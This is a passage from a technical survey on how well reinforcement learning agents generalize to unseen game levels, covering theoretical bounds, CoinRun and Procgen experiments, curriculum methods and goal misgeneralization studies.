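|GenGap(π)| ≤ *c* · √( ln(2|Π| / δ) / (2*n*) )

Here *c* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, |Π| is the number of policies in the set, and *n* is the number of independent episodes. If a policy always gets the same result on a given level, each training level counts as one episode, so *n* is the number of training levels.

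The bound assumes that the training and test levels are drawn independently from the same distribution, that scores have a fixed range, and that the set of policies is finite and chosen before training. For a single policy chosen in advance, the training score is an average over a random sample of levels, so its error shrinks with the square root of the number of levels. But training picks whichever policy scores best on these particular levels, so the bound has to hold for every policy it might have picked, which is why |Π| appears. The bound shrinks at the same rate as the error for a single policy, so halving it takes four times as many levels.

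For a real agent, the bound is very loose. A hypothetical network with 100,000 32-bit weights can represent up to 2^3,200,000 policies, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 2.2 million. If an agent scores 1 for solving a level and 0 for failing, then with 4,000 training levels the bound is √(2,200,000 / 8,000), or about 17, which is useless because the gap can never exceed 1. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take about 110 million levels. The larger network in the CoinRun experiments had a measured gap of 0.018 with 4,000 training levels.

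The bound is loose because it allows for every setting of the weights, including settings that training would never reach. Bertran and colleagues replace the number of policies with the amount of information that the trained policy retains about its training levels. Their bound is tighter if the policy retains little, but by their formula it exceeds the full range of scores once the policy retains more than about 0.7 bits per level. Zhang and colleagues trained agents that memorized which objects to collect in each of 1,000 mazes, and those agents had probably retained more than that.

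Bounds can still give useful guarantees when the training method is designed around them. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) fix a probability distribution over policies before training, then train the policy to minimize a bound that grows as training moves away from that distribution. With 1,000 simulated training environments, they guaranteed that a ground robot would cross new ones without a collision 87.9% of the time on average. For a neural network that controlled a grasping arm, 2,000 training objects gave a guaranteed success rate of 70.6%. A real drone with a guarantee of 88.6% succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. These tasks are simpler than most video games.

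More training levels do not always help, and a small gap between training and test scores can go with a low score. Suppose a prize is behind the left door in half of all levels and behind the right door in the other half, with no visible clue. Any policy will win about half the time on new levels, whereas an agent that knew which level it was in would always win. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* that in problems of this kind, no policy can be nearly optimal in each new environment without first interacting with it, however many environments it trained on. Training can still produce a policy that is nearly the best on average. To come within ε of the best average score, their method needs a number of environments proportional to 1/ε² and to the logarithm of a measure of how many different policies there are.

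Ye and colleagues also study agents that continue learning in the test environment. Earlier training can help when the agent has little time to learn there. But with enough time, in some hard cases, even perfect knowledge of the distribution of environments cannot reduce the total reward lost while learning by more than a factor of 16.

### Problems that no fixed number of levels can solve

In *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021) construct a family of problems in which training on a huge number of environments isn't enough. Each environment has its own code of *T* binary digits, and the states the agent passes through almost always spell out that code. Only the last action matters, and the correct one depends on the code, so the agent has no way to know which action is correct for a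 code that did not come up in training.

Codes of 20 binary digits have about a million possible values. An agent that trains on a million random draws will still miss about 37% of them, because many draws repeat. Each extra digit doubles the number of environments, so any fixed number of training levels is too few for some problem. A guarantee has to assume that the environments share some structure, so that the agent can learn about one from experience in another.

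Even a lot of shared structure may not be enough. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) consider environments with the same states and actions, where episodes last *H* steps and earn at most 1 point in total. If the rewards per step differ between environments by much less than 1/*H*, the problem is trivial, because any policy scores almost the same in all of them. For example, over 100 steps, differences of 0.0001 per step add up to at most 0.01.

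The problem can become much harder when the environments differ by around 1/*H*. Malik and colleagues assume that a single policy is optimal from the starting state in every environment, and that each environment is easy to solve on its own. They call this kind of similarity Weak Proximity. In the worst case, finding a policy that does well across the environments still takes a number of trials that grows exponentially with the length of the episode or with the number of features that describe a state and action. Their worst-case example is a branching tree of choices. An agent can quickly find a good route in any one environment, but the route that is good in all of them could be anywhere in the tree. With two actions and 40 steps, there are about a trillion routes.

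This result is about the number of trials, where a trial is one action tried in one state, and it sets no limit on new environments. It therefore shows that finding the shared policy can take too long even with unlimited levels, not that an agent needs exponentially many levels.

The problem becomes tractable under a stronger condition, Strong Proximity, which requires one policy to be nearly optimal from every state, not just from the start. An algorithm can then choose each action by averaging how well it could do after that action in many sampled environments. Under the weaker condition, those averages can mislead, because each environment may need a different continuation. The proof also requires that actions have the same, fully predictable effects in every environment. To come within ε of the best average score with probability 1 − δ, apart from errors due to imperfect assumptions,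 the algorithm samples

*n* = (*H*² / ε²) · ln(2*H*|*A*| / δ)

environments for each step of the episode, where |*A*| is the number of actions. For 100 steps, 15 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 11 million environments per step. "Tractable" here means that the number doesn't grow exponentially, not that it is small. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy setting. It would not cover CoinRun, for example, where the same jump can land safely in one level and on an obstacle in another.

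*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) relates the number of training tasks needed to the number of independent ways the tasks can vary. In one example, the agent has to find a goal somewhere on a semicircle. There are infinitely many possible tasks, but each can be described by a single number, the angle. If describing a task takes *d* numbers and the distribution of tasks is smooth, the paper's bound on the agent's shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks roughly as *n* to the power −1/(2 + *d*), where *n* is the number of training tasks. Halving the bound takes about 8 times as many tasks when *d* is 1, and about 4,000 times as many when *d* is 10. This supports the earlier objection that the number of seeds is a crude measure of variety.

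### Recent theory and what it leaves to experiment

Work from 2024 and 2025 continues to look for useful kinds of shared structure. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes that rewards and dynamics change smoothly with the context, as they might with friction or mass. Its method uses experience from one training context to estimate outcomes in nearby ones, so the agent can train on only a few contexts. This approach is less promising for mazes, where moving one wall can change the whole route.

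*Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies agents that face visual distractions at test time. According to its bound, the generalization gap can be small only if the network represents training and test images similarly, which is the only factor a designer can control. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that learn from recorded play. It extends to them the earlier finding that no method can guarantee the optimal policy for each new environment.

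None of this work provides a practical way to calculate how many training levels an agent needs in a game like CoinRun. Applying the result of Rimon and colleagues would require knowing how many independent ways the levels vary, which nobody can determine from a level generator. The similarity conditions describe only the environments, but the number of levels needed in CoinRun also depended on the network. For now, researchers can find the number for a particular game and agent only by experiment.

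## Experiments that keep the levels fixed and change the learning method

An agent that plays badly on unseen levels may need more training levels or a better way of learning from the ones it has. In CoinRun, a larger network trained on 500 levels did about as well on unseen levels as a small one trained on 4,000. Many later studies therefore kept the training set at 200 or 500 levels and changed the learning method.

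### Regularization on CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues tried several standard regularization techniques on agents with the larger network, all trained on 500 CoinRun levels. An L2 penalty discourages large weights. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Their image augmentation covers random rectangles of the screen with random colours. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside the network using averages over the current batch of play.

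All four techniques helped, though dropout helped less than the L2 penalty. Combining the L2 penalty, augmentation and batch normalization worked only slightly better than using one of them alone, which suggests that they address much the same problem.

Cobbe and colleagues added randomness during training, either by sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one or by increasing PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out. The two methods raised the score on unseen levels by similar amounts, and each helped more than any of the four regularization techniques. The comparison isn't exact, because these agents trained for 512 million steps and the agents with an L2 penalty for only 256 million. Randomness also combined poorly with the other techniques, and Cobbe and colleagues could not explain why.

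In the maze experiments of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, random actions during training did not prevent memorization. The difference may be because small mistakes have more severe consequences in CoinRun. A random action that interrupts a memorized running jump can be fatal, so training could favor more cautious play that also works on other levels. Nobody has tested this explanation, but Cobbe and colleagues expect the benefit of random actions to vary a lot between games.

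### Larger networks on Procgen

Cobbe and colleagues later tested network size on all 16 Procgen games. They multiplied the number of filters in each layer of the larger CoinRun network by 1, 2 and 4, which multiplied the number of weights by about 1, 4 and 16. They also tested the small network from the Atari work.

Wider networks learned faster and scored higher on unseen levels, although some games benefited more than others. The small network almost completely failed to learn on Procgen, even though it had solved 90% of unseen levels in CoinRun when given unlimited training levels. The finding from CoinRun that a weaker network can catch up by training on more levels therefore does not hold for Procgen as a whole.

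### Separating the policy from the value estimate

PPO learns a value estimate alongside the policy. The value estimate predicts the total future reward from the current screen, and PPO uses it to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. A single network usually produces both the policy and the value estimate. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this sharing causes overfitting.

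Their example is two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game, that start with the same layout but have different backgrounds. In both, the agent should move right. But a PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and later rewards count for slightly less, so the 10 points for finishing are worth about 9.76 at the start of the short level and 9.51 at the start of the long one. The agent cannot see how long a level is, so to predict these values it has to recognize the level, for instance by its background. If the policy uses the same internal features, it may come to depend on the background too.

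Their method, IDAAC, makes three changes to PPO:

1. One network learns the policy and another learns the value estimate.
2. The policy network also learns to predict the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. Earlier work had found that a policy network learns poorly without some extra signal of this kind, and the advantage depends less than the value on how many steps remain.
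3. A third network, the discriminator, looks at the policy network's features for two screens from the same episode and guesses which came first. The policy network learns to make this guess as uncertain as possible, which discourages it from encoding how much of the level is left.

The policy network maximizes

*J* = *J*<sub>policy</sub> + α*S* − 0.25*L*<sub>A</sub> − 0.001*L*<sub>E</sub>

where *J*<sub>policy</sub> is PPO's usual objective, *S* is the entropy bonus with weight α, *L*<sub>A</sub> is the error in the predicted advantage, and *L*<sub>E</sub> is lowest when the discriminator is completely unsure.

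Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on 200 easy levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps, with ten runs per method. The table shows their scores, converted to Procgen's standard scale and then averaged over the 16 games. On this scale, 0 is the score of an agent trained with its screen blanked out and 1 is roughly the best achievable score. UCB-DrAC is an image augmentation method. Phasic policy gradient (PPG) is a variant of PPO that trains the policy and the value estimate in partly separate phases.

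| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| UCB-DrAC | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| PPG | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| IDAAC | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

IDAAC did best on unseen levels, though it earned only about half of the available score there, and it had the smallest gap between training and unseen levels. PPG did better than IDAAC in training but worse on unseen levels, so a method that learns faster does not always generalize better.

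The discriminator contributed very little. Without it, the average score on unseen levels was 162% of PPO's, compared with 164% for the full method, and the variation between runs was about 6 points. Scores fell more when the policy network predicted the value instead of the advantage, and when a single network learned both the policy and the value. This supports the claim that learning the value harms the policy, although Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps.

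The improvement was also uneven. IDAAC's score on unseen levels was about five times PPO's in BigFish and more than four times PPO's in Plunder, a shooting game. In the other 14 games, it was about a third higher on average. In Maze, IDAAC scored 5.6 on unseen levels and PPO scored 5.5. The gap between training and unseen levels in Maze shrank from 3.6 points with PPO to 0.8 with IDAAC, almost entirely because the training score fell from 9.1 to 6.4. In Heist, IDAAC scored 3.5 on unseen levels, the same as an agent that cannot see the screen.

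### Choosing which levels to replay

Most methods sample training levels uniformly at random. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) instead replays more often the levels from which the agent seems likely to learn most. The method (PLR) only needs to be able to reload a level by its seed, so it requires no control over how the generator works.

After each episode, PLR scores the level by the average size of the errors in the agent's value estimates. These errors are small when the agent always fails or always solves a level, because it learns to predict that outcome. They should be largest on levels the agent solves only some of the time, where practice is also most likely to help.

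PLR then ranks the levels by score and chooses the next one to replay with probability

*P*(level) = (1 − ρ) · *P*<sub>score</sub> + ρ · *P*<sub>stale</sub>

*P*<sub>score</sub> favours levels with a high rank. *P*<sub>stale</sub> is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level, so no score gets too far out of date. On Procgen, ρ was 0.1 and *P*<sub>score</sub> was proportional to 1/rank<sup>10</sup>, so the top-ranked level gets about 99.9% of *P*<sub>score</sub>. PLR therefore replays that level until its score drops, except in the tenth of replays that it chooses by staleness. PLR improved on random sampling only when it used scores and staleness together.

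With 200 easy Procgen levels, PLR scored 128% of what PPO scored with random sampling, and the improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. Combining PLR with UCB-DrAC raised this to 176%. On the scale in the table above, PLR alone averages 0.41 on unseen levels and the combination averages 0.52, about the same as IDAAC. Unlike the regularizers in CoinRun, the two methods seem to address different problems. Much of the combined improvement comes from one game, Dodgeball, where the score rose from 1.7 to 10.3.

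In a maze game with locked doors and hidden keys, an agent trained with PLR on 6,000 levels did better on unseen levels than one trained on random samples from all of the roughly four billion available. The order of the levels evidently mattered more than their number. As training went on, PLR moved from easier to harder levels without any information about their difficulty. But the result is an average of only three runs, and an agent trained on randomly sampled hard levels may fail because it rarely finds a reward, which more levels would not fix.

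### Designing levels for the agent

Other methods use the level generator to build suitable levels, an approach called unsupervised environment design. The agent no longer has a fixed set of levels, so experiments with these methods test whether improving the levels can substitute for adding more.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduces PAIRED, which trains a level designer and two players, the protagonist and the antagonist. The designer's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, an estimate of *regret*, the amount by which a player falls short of the best possible score. An impossible level gives the designer no reward because both players fail, whereas a designer rewarded only for the protagonist's failure could build impossible levels. The designer therefore has to find possible levels that the protagonist has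 not yet mastered, and these get harder as the protagonist improves. The paper reports that PAIRED leads to better zero-shot performance in new environments than training on randomly generated levels.

PAIRED can also go wrong by producing simple levels that happen to suit the antagonist, as it often did in a car-racing game (Jiang, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2023). ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), needs neither an antagonist nor a trained designer. It starts with simple levels, replays those with high estimated regret, makes small changes to them, and keeps the changed versions that also have high estimated regret. Repeated changes can turn an almost empty room into a difficult maze.

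Both methods have a theoretical guarantee that if training reaches an equilibrium, where no participant can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the agent's policy minimizes its worst-case regret. However, training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The true regret is also unknown, because nobody knows the best possible score on a new level, so ACCEL and later versions of PLR use rough estimates.

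These estimates turned out to be poor. Rutherford and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that the usual scoring rules tracked how often the agent succeeded rather than its regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. On a simulated robot navigation task, the established methods had no clear advantage over random sampling. A simpler rule worked better. If the agent solves a level with probability *p*, the rule gives it a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. (DeepMind's XLand project also filtered out tasks that were too easy or too hard.)

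This is evidence against the scoring rules but not against curricula in general, since the better rule is also a curriculum. It also does not contradict PLR's Procgen results, because Rutherford and colleagues tested different environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses PLR to choose which levels to replay, and describes it as effective and widely adopted. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) looks for better estimates of regret.

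### The 2020 Procgen competition

Researchers who propose a method usually also choose and tune the baseline they compare it with. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a more independent test, a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference that drew 545 registered participants and 4,805 submissions.

Participants submitted training code rather than trained agents. The organizers used the code to train an agent on each game for 8 million steps, with a limit of two hours on one graphics processor, and tested each agent on 1,000 random levels. They scored the ten finalists on the 16 public games and on four hidden ones, named Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone. One track limited training to 200 levels per game, and the other had no limit on levels. The table gives average scores, on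 a scale from about 0 to 1, for the top two teams in the 200-level track and the organizers' PPO baseline.

| Entry | Method | 200 levels | Unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | PPG | 0.608 | 0.768 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| Baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 |

The hidden games prevented participants from tuning their code to every game in the test. The code trained a new agent on each hidden game before testing it, so the results do not show whether an agent could play an unfamiliar game. The final ranking averages all 20 games, so it does not show whether, or by how much, the methods did worse on the hidden ones.

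MSRL kept the PPO algorithm, added an L2 penalty, enlarged the network and carefully tuned the settings, and scored more than two and a half times as high as the baseline. Augmentation, dropout and batch normalization had all helped in CoinRun but did not help MSRL. When a new method beats an untuned PPO baseline, some of its apparent advantage may therefore come from the weakness of the baseline.

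Another team, Gamma, found that its agents got stuck when they always took the most likely action, because they would repeat a wrong move forever if it changed nothing. Sampling from the policy's probabilities made them too erratic. Sampling with more weight on the likely actions raised the score in every game. Keshari later measured how much the method of choosing actions can affect a Procgen score.

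### Later results with 200 levels

Some later methods address an agent's uncertainty about what to do on a new level. Ghosh and colleagues described this uncertainty as an epistemic POMDP. They trained several policies on different subsets of the training levels and penalized the policies for disagreeing. They reported better scores on unseen Procgen levels than with standard methods.

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, also train several policies to seek reward, and a separate one that only explores. When the reward-seeking policies agree on an action, the agent takes it. When they disagree, the agent explores until it reaches a place where they agree. After training on 200 levels, it solved 83% of unseen levels in Maze and 74% in Heist, which correspond to scores of about 8.3 and 7.4. IDAAC scored 5.6 and 3.5. So 200 levels are enough to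 learn to play these two games fairly well, even though PPO and IDAAC learned almost nothing from them that carried over to unseen levels. The agent succeeds partly by searching the new level during the episode, which a zero-shot test allows.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) also uses 200 Procgen levels, and combines PLR with a learned simulation of the game so the agent can practise on imagined levels. The gap persists for ordinary PPO, as in Keshari's Heist results. Scores from different papers are hard to rank because they depend on training length and the rule for choosing actions as well as the method.

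### How many levels a better method is worth

CoinRun gives the clearest measure of how many extra training levels a change in learning method can replace, because Cobbe and colleagues tested both networks on the same range of training sets. The small network needed between 4,000 and 8,000 levels to match the larger network trained on 500, or 8 to 16 times as many. This ratio depends on the size of the training set. The larger network had no advantage at 100 levels, but when it was trained on 2,000, the small network could not clearly match it with any number of levels.

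The same data allow a rough estimate of how many extra training levels a regularization technique is worth. For the larger network, going from 500 levels to 1,000 raised the share of unseen levels solved from 80% to 85%, and going to 2,000 raised it to 91%. At 500 levels, a technique that adds 5 percentage points therefore helps about as much as doubling the number of training levels, and one that adds 11 points helps about as much as quadrupling it. Cobbe and colleagues published their regularization results as graphs, which are too coarse to convert each technique's gain into an exact number of levels.

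This conversion isn't possible for IDAAC or for PLR on Procgen, because their studies used 200 easy levels, while the main experiment that varied the number of Procgen levels used the hard versions of the games and eight times as much training.

In the competition, the winning entry scored 0.608 with 200 levels, while the baseline scored 0.370 with unlimited levels, so within 8 million steps a better method raised the score more than unlimited levels did. But better methods did not make additional levels less useful. With unlimited levels, the winner scored 0.160 higher and the baseline 0.170 higher. Across all ten finalists, the difference ranged from 0.14 to 0.32, though teams could enter different code in each track.

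## Experiments that change what varies between training and test

Most of the experiments above drew their training and test levels from the same generator, so anything that was constant in training was also constant in the test. In other studies, the test levels change a feature that was fixed or varied only a little in training. Agents often fail these tests, even after training on 100,000 levels or on a new level in every episode.

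### From generated levels to human-designed ones

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) presents level generators for four 2D games. The player finds a key and a door in Zelda, collects gems while dodging bullets in Solarfox, crosses roads and rivers in Frogs, and gathers gems among falling boulders in Boulderdash. Each generator has a difficulty setting from 0 to 1, which controls how many dangers and collectable objects a level has and how complex its layout is. At the hardest setting, there are around 10²⁴ possible levels.

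Justesen and colleagues trained their agents with A2C, an older relative of PPO, on a newly generated level in every episode. Some agents always trained at difficulty 1. Others used an automatic curriculum, in which the difficulty started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. The researchers then tested the agents on 30 new generated levels at difficulty 1 and on five human-designed levels. The table shows average scores, with the highest possible score in brackets.

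| Game | Training difficulty | Generated levels | Human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda | Fixed | 4.38 (6.87) | 1.39 (8.40) |
| Zelda | Adaptive | 4.51 (6.87) | 2.41 (8.40) |
| Solarfox | Fixed | 32.43 (51.83) | 28.39 (46.00) |
| Solarfox | Adaptive | 21.40 (51.83) | 17.30 (46.00) |
| Frogs | Fixed | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.00 (1.00) |
| Frogs | Adaptive | 0.57 (1.00) | 0.00 (1.00) |
| Boulderdash | Fixed | 8.32 (29.80) | 6.97 (50.00) |
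| Boulderdash | Adaptive | 4.86 (29.80) | 1.77 (50.00) |

In Solarfox, the agent trained at fixed difficulty earned a little over 60% of the available score on both generated and human-designed levels, though this comes from a single training run. In Frogs, the adaptive agents won 57% of the generated levels but none of the human-designed ones. They had overfitted to the generator and could win new levels only when the same program had made them.

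A small comparison in Zelda suggests that the kind of training level can matter more than the number. After 60 million steps, agents trained on four human-designed levels scored 1.91 on the fifth, while agents trained with the adaptive generator scored 0.96. On generated levels, the agents trained on human-designed levels scored 2.37, and those trained with the generator scored 4.28. Only one human-designed level was left for testing, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

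Justesen and colleagues also compared the layouts of 1,000 generated levels per game with the human-designed ones. In Solarfox, the human-designed levels fell into the same groups as the generated ones. In Boulderdash, all five human-designed levels were very different from the generated ones, probably because the generated levels were more varied and cave-like. One human-designed Frogs level has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four were fairly similar to some generated levels, but the agents also lost on those. Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain these losses, so similarity of layout is only a rough guide to how well an agent will do.

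The adaptive difficulty was essential in Frogs, where agents that trained only on the hardest levels learned nothing. In Boulderdash, however, the agents kept dying once boulders and enemies appeared, and the difficulty never rose above about 0.2. They therefore trained only on easy levels and never saw most of the variety in the full set. On the human-designed levels, they scored slightly below random play.

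### Moving the coin in CoinRun

The goal in Frogs is always at the top of the screen, so an agent could win by learning to go up, without learning what the goal looks like. CoinRun has the same weakness, because its coin is always at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, then tested them with the coin in random places they could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

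Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. An agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), for example, does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

The problem can be hard to see from scores alone. A later paper, titled *CoinRun* (2023) after the game, repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a character running through the level often hits the coin by accident. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from better avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck.

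Another possible explanation was that the agents were heading for the wall, which was next to the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. However, its value estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to the estimate. Apparently, the policy had learned to move right, while the value estimate depended on the wall, and neither depended much on the coin.

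Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and doing it in more levels helped further. This is the clearest evidence that the number of levels matters less than what varies across them, because moving the coin changes the training levels without adding more.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent, a mouse, to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, and gradually enlarged the region. Performance improved, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In the CoinRun experiment, a few levels covered the full range of coin positions,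 whereas in the maze experiment the cheese's position varied in every level, but only slightly. The comparison isn't controlled, since the games differ, but it suggests that a few examples from the full range can improve generalization more than many from a narrow one.

### Physics inside and outside the training range

A feature can also vary in training without varying enough. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a one-legged robot hop. The agents received physical measurements such as positions and speeds, not images. Each task had three versions:

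- In the fixed version, every physical parameter kept its default value.
- In the random version, each parameter varied within a range around the default.
- In the extreme version, each parameter took values just outside that range, on either side.

For the two-legged robot, for example, the default friction was 0.8, the random range was 0.5 to 1.1, and the extreme values were 0.2 to 0.5 and 1.1 to 1.4.

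The agents trained for 15,000 episodes. *Interpolation* is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the random version. *Extrapolation* combines three harder tests, listed here with the training version first: fixed to random, fixed to extreme, and random to extreme. The table gives percentages averaged over the six tasks. EPOpt concentrates training on the 10% of episodes with the lowest reward. RL² is a meta-reinforcement learning method that gives the agent two episodes to adjust to the current physics.

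| Method | Fixed version | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |

Without any special method for generalization, A2C and PPO coped fairly well with new values inside the training range (interpolation). They did worse outside it (extrapolation), by an amount that depended heavily on the task. On the pole-balancing task, A2C succeeded 100% of the time in interpolation and 93.6% in extrapolation. On the hopping task, PPO's success rate fell from 85.5% with fixed physics to 39.7% in interpolation and 10.4% in extrapolation.

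Two of the extrapolation score's three parts come from agents trained with fixed physics, so the score partly measures the effect of having no variety in training. Extreme physics may also simply be harder, since a very light, long pole is difficult for any agent to balance. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that agents trained on the fixed version would struggle on the random version and fail on the extreme one. The experiment shows that agents usually perform worse outside their training range, but the size of the drop depends on the ranges chosen.

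### New artwork in Obstacle Tower

Obstacle Tower is a 3D game in which the player climbs a tower floor by floor, solving puzzles, avoiding enemies and finding keys. The generator varies the layout and lighting, and each floor has a visual theme that sets its textures and the shapes of its objects. In *Obstacle Tower*, Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 100 towers with two themes, "Ancient" and "Moorish". They tested the agents on five new towers, first with the same themes and then with a third, "Industrial". Fifteen employees of Unity, the company that made the game, also played, and their first five minutes counted as training. The table gives the average number of floors completed, out of 25.

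| Player | New towers, familiar themes | New towers, new theme |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15.6 | 9.3 |
| Rainbow | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| PPO | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Rainbow's score fell by about three quarters on the new theme. People's scores fell by about 40%, so the change of artwork made the game noticeably harder for them too. PPO's small drop is weak evidence that it generalized, because it could hardly complete a floor even with familiar artwork.

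The agents trained on 100 layouts but only two visual themes, and a person would not normally try to infer what doors can look like from two examples. Juliani and colleagues did not try training on more themes with the same 100 layouts, so their result shows that two themes were too few for these agents, but not how many would be enough. The agents also played poorly in general. They got stuck at the fifth floor, where locked doors first appear, perhaps because they had no long-term memory.

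### Objects and viewpoint in a simulated room

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) studied whether an agent can carry out instructions that combine familiar words in new ways. Their agent moved around a simulated 3D room with a first-person view and received short written instructions. In one experiment, it learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time.

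Negation was harder. The agent learned to find any object by name, but it learned "not" instructions, which ask for an object other than the one named, with only some of the names. At test time, it had to follow "not" instructions with other names. The room contained two objects, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Names used with "not" in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with other names |
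|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

When trained with six names, the agent did worse than chance, going more often to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a reference to the other five training objects, rather than learning what "not" means in general. When trained with 100 names, it usually applied "not" correctly to new ones. The number of names matters because the names are what change in the test. Training on a thousand room layouts with the same six names would presumably have helped much less, though nobody tested this.

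The agent's point of view affected generalization even when the task stayed the same. Hill and colleagues trained agents to put three objects on a bed and to lift seven others, then tested whether they could put those seven on the bed. Agents succeeded 40% of the time in a 2D grid seen from above, with the whole grid fixed on the screen. They succeeded 60% of the time when the view showed a smaller area centred on the agent, and 63% of the time in the 3D room. Each figure is an average of only five agents, and results in the grid varied a lot, but both improvements over the fixed view were statistically significant.

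With a centred view, the agent is always in the same place in the image, so approaching an object looks much the same anywhere in the room. The agent does not have to learn the behaviour separately for each location. In control experiments, merely hiding part of the grid did not produce the same benefit.

An agent that could move around also generalized better than a network that saw only a single still image. Both had to pick the object matching an instruction, and they used almost the same network and the same training instructions. On new combinations of colour and shape, the still-image network was right 80% of the time, while the agent was right every time. The agent saw each object from many angles, which Hill and colleagues compare to image augmentation. Some useful variety can therefore come from how an agent observes its environment, without the designer adding objects or levels.

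### Whether a wider generator solves the problem

These failures may have occurred because the generators were too narrow, in which case wider ones would fix them. The evidence supports this wherever researchers have added the missing variety. Moving the coin in a few training levels largely fixed the failure in CoinRun, and using more names largely fixed the failure on negation.

Shah and colleagues give another example, a grid game in which the agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In longer test episodes, they kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes also experienced the later period without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

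One objection to adding variation in training is that designers must know what to vary before they see the failure. Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin because they had built the test around it. CoinRun's original designers had varied the layout, the obstacles and the difficulty, but left the coin in one place. Designers may also have to decide what they want in cases they never considered. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so more mazes with yellow lines would not have settled the question.

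Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a bot that demonstrated that order. When Shah and colleagues substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it, although it was losing points and could observe its own rewards. The bot's reliability should have varied during training, but this was easy to overlook.

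In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) test whether the training procedure can find the important levels by itself. They first ask how rare those levels can be. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a share α of training levels has the cheese away from its usual corner. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most α from its average score. If training only gets within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, then training may settle on this agent. With α at 1% and ε at 2%, for instance, this can happen even if the agent fails on every level where the cheese is away from the corner.

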